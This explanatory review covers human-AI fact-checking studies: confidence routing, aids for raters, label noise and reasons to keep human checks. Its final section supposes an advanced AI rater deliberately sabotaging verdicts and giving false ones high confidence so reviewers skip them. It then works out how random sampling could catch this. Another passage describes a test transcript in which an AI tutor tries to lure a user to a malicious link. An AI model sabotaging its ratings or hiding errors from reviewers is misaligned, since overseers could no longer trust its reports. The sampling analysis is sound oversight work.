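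Let *s* be the share of claims that go to people, *h* people's accuracy on those claims and *m* the model's accuracy on them. Compared with using the model alone, routing changes overall accuracy by

gain = s·(h − m)

People can be less accurate than the model overall and still help, as long as they are more accurate than it on the claims they receive.

Jain and colleagues compared people with the model on their full set of 1,918 sentences. Unaided individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the model 87.7%. Majority votes were more accurate than individuals but less accurate than the model (the paper gives 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another).

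The 280 sentences with a confidence score of 62% or less made up 14.6% of the set. On these, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending these sentences to people added 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or 1.6 points, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = .012). This worked because the low-confidence sentences were much harder than the rest for the model but only somewhat harder for people.

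When people could also see the assistant's search results and quotes, their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This left about 69 fewer errors than the model made alone. At roughly five ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, removing each error took nearly an hour and a half of rating time.

The figures also show the limit of routing. The model made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences above the threshold, which nobody checked. Even if people had judged all 280 routed sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

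### How much of the gain came from practice

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. They collected the aided ratings after the others and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part again, so some of the 264 raters had more practice.

In between, they compared nine aids, which gives a cleaner estimate because separate groups worked at the same time. There, quotes raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points. By the routing formula, that would add only 0.9 points to overall accuracy, less than half of the reported 2.0. But majority voting can enlarge a gain in individual accuracy, so the quotes may have contributed more.

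In a later wave, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and quotes no longer gave a significant benefit (p = .647). Practice seems to have mainly helped people who had no aid. On the 280 sentences, unaided individuals' accuracy rose from 67.3% in the middle experiment to 74.1%, while the accuracy of individuals with quotes rose only from 73.3% to about 76%. Learning may not explain all of the improvement, since people who found the task difficult may have stopped taking part.

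The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, now lowered accuracy. Individuals who saw it were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided individuals (p = .004).

| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first wave | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with quotes, after the first two waves | 84.5% | 91.3% |
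| Unaided people, later wave | about 78% | 90.3% |
| People with quotes, later wave | about 80% | 90.5% |
| People with the full output, later wave | about 69% | 88.9% |

All the human figures in the table are majority votes, and those marked "about" are calculated from the routing formula. The later wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which probably made its majority votes somewhat less accurate. Even so, unaided people in that wave came within a point of the 91.3% result. The evidence for routing is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding quotes improves on it.

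The size of the routing gain is also somewhat uncertain. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, and a threshold chosen this way tends to do worse on new ones. The later wave tested the threshold with new ratings, but on sentences where the model's verdicts were already known.

### A test on harder and more varied questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that routing added much less. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual search, long stories, expert science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and three to five crowdworkers answered it independently. The crowdworkers could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as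 they didn't rely on AI alone.

The researchers left one source, SimpleQA Verified, out of the routing test because the model was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to choose thresholds and tested routing on the other 952. People's majority answer was right on 49.9% of these, the model on 68.9%, and the best routing method on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the model alone is about four questions and could easily be due to chance.

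On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and most people were right, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. Most of that gain was not achieved because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The results on factual questions are more like DeepMind's. On 180 search questions, the majority answer from people was right 69.4% of the time, the model 86.7%, and routing 88.3%. Routing's gain of 1.6 points over the model is the same as in DeepMind's first test, but here it comes from only three questions. Confidence may be a better guide on factual questions than on tasks such as detecting deception.

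People and the model also made different kinds of factual errors. All 12 search questions that the model missed and people got right needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better on questions that chained several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A system could perhaps route questions by the number of steps they need, but 12 questions are too few to establish a rule.

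### Two answers, or part of the question

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One group saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Another group worked on parts of the question, in a process called subtask delegation:

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each with a confidence score.
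2. People answer the smaller questions on which the score is below 0.8, and can change the other answers.
3. The model combines everything into a final answer.

| Low-confidence test questions | No aid | Two likeliest answers | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |
| 46 the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| 76 the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
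| 20 factual search questions | 31.7% | 36.7% | 49.2% |

The table gives individual accuracy. The model alone was right on 37.7% of the 122 questions and 30.0% of the factual ones.

Showing people two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = .213). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, but people who saw the answers did no worse than unaided people when the model was wrong.

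Suggestions showed signs of harm on factual questions. On eight of 30 low-confidence search questions, both suggestions were wrong and so was the majority of people who saw them, although the unaided majority had been right. On the 20 in the test set, suggestions raised individual accuracy slightly but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 30%, a difference of only three questions, perhaps because the voters shared the same mistakes.

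Subtask delegation did best on factual search. Its majority votes were right on 11 of the 20 questions, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the model. These questions often need several facts, and people can look up the ones the model is unsure about. Nearly half of the subtasks went to people.

The method failed when the model split the question badly. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. All ten of the model's questions were about gardening, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People who used this method judged none of the deception transcripts correctly. Someone who checks a factual claim by answering only the model's smaller questions also can't correct for a question the model left out.

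### How current models compare with human raters

Studies from 2026 suggest that models now agree with human raters about as well as raters agree with one another. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts checking medical conclusions spent an average of six minutes per fact. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and sometimes better.

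Agreement can depend on the rater's standards. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared two models' judgments with those of two annotators on whether sources supported claims. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims, of which Gemini-3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. The other annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged. The researchers attribute this to the model's stricter rule against overstatement.

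Such studies can't easily show that a model has overtaken people, because people produce the labels. Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of true-or-false claims, the labels are right on a share *L*, and their errors are independent. The model's measured accuracy is then

p·L + (1 − p)·(1 − L)

If the model is right 95% of the time (*p*) and the labels are right 90% of the time (*L*), the model appears to be right only 86% of the time. Even a perfect model would score only 90%.

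Reviews of disagreements show that a model is sometimes right when a person is wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Huang and colleagues reviewed disagreements between their verification agent and the published labels of two other datasets. After the review, their estimate of the agent's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one dataset and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other.

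These revised estimates may be too high because only disagreements between the model and the labels were reviewed. This can remove errors wrongly attributed to the model, but it can't reveal claims where the model and the label are both wrong.

Disagreements can also help people see which claims to recheck. Huang and colleagues asked their PhD-level specialists to reconsider a claim when an agent disagreed with its current label, and showed them the written reasons for both sides. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden test claims before the first round of review and 80.4% after it. The first agent was right on about 73%. The specialists adopted the agent's answer in 80% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own in 83% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

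So people can improve on a more accurate model if they are good at judging its reasons. The people in this experiment were specialists, though, and taking a second look may also have helped them. Agents that reviewed each other's answers also improved on the answers they reviewed, so the experiment doesn't show that the reviewer has to be human.

Specialists didn't need to review every disagreement. After three rounds, accuracy was 90.9% when they reviewed all of them, 89.5% when they reviewed three quarters and 76.2% when they reviewed one quarter. These figures come from replaying the recorded decisions, not from new experiments.

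Another option is for people to check only the claims that directly answer the user's question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* found that all six models it tested were less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so this would save most of the work and cover the errors most likely to mislead the user. It would help only if people were more accurate than the model on those claims, which the study did not test.

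### Reasons to keep human checks

Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain useful because they have different weaknesses from AI systems, even if they make more mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of claims, a person is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 27.5% of claims, and those disagreements will include three quarters of the model's errors. If a specialist settles the disagreements and is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 97.4%.

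However, the specialist has to review more than a quarter of the claims, and must be right on more than 86% of them to improve on the model. The benefit is also smaller if the claims that mislead the model mislead people too, as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. A second model might do the first check more cheaply, but it may share the first model's errors.

Model quality can also change unexpectedly. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on a benchmark by the company Vectara, Gemini 4 Argon added claims the source did not support in 12.1% of summaries, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who stopped checking after a good result from an older model could miss such a change. But regular tests on claims with known answers would reveal it without people having to review every new verdict.

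An advanced model could also deliberately sabotage its ratings. Jain and colleagues argue that people shouldn't fully trust AI raters without better ways to supervise them. Routing by confidence offers little protection, since a model could give its false verdicts high scores to keep people from reviewing them. Developers would also need to check a random sample of confident verdicts.

Suppose 1% of those verdicts are deliberately false. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false verdict. If reviewers recognize 60% of the false verdicts they see, the chance of catching at least one is 84%. But if they also reject 20% of the correct verdicts, they will raise about 60 false alarms while catching about two false verdicts. Reviewers who are less accurate than the model can therefore help detect sabotage only if someone more reliable investigates their objections.

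Jain and colleagues also argue that people have to supply the values used to judge AI systems. That argument is weaker for factual claims, since a majority can't make a false statement true. But it does apply to choosing standards, such as whether "all restrictions" is an acceptable simplification when a few remain. People can set such rules without judging every claim themselves.

Accountability is a separate reason. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, and in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* describes how a court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist without being a better judge of legal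 arguments than the model. A program could do the same search, but the court would still need a person to hold responsible. The proposed rule can't ensure accuracy by itself, because a lawyer can sign a filing without opening the sources.
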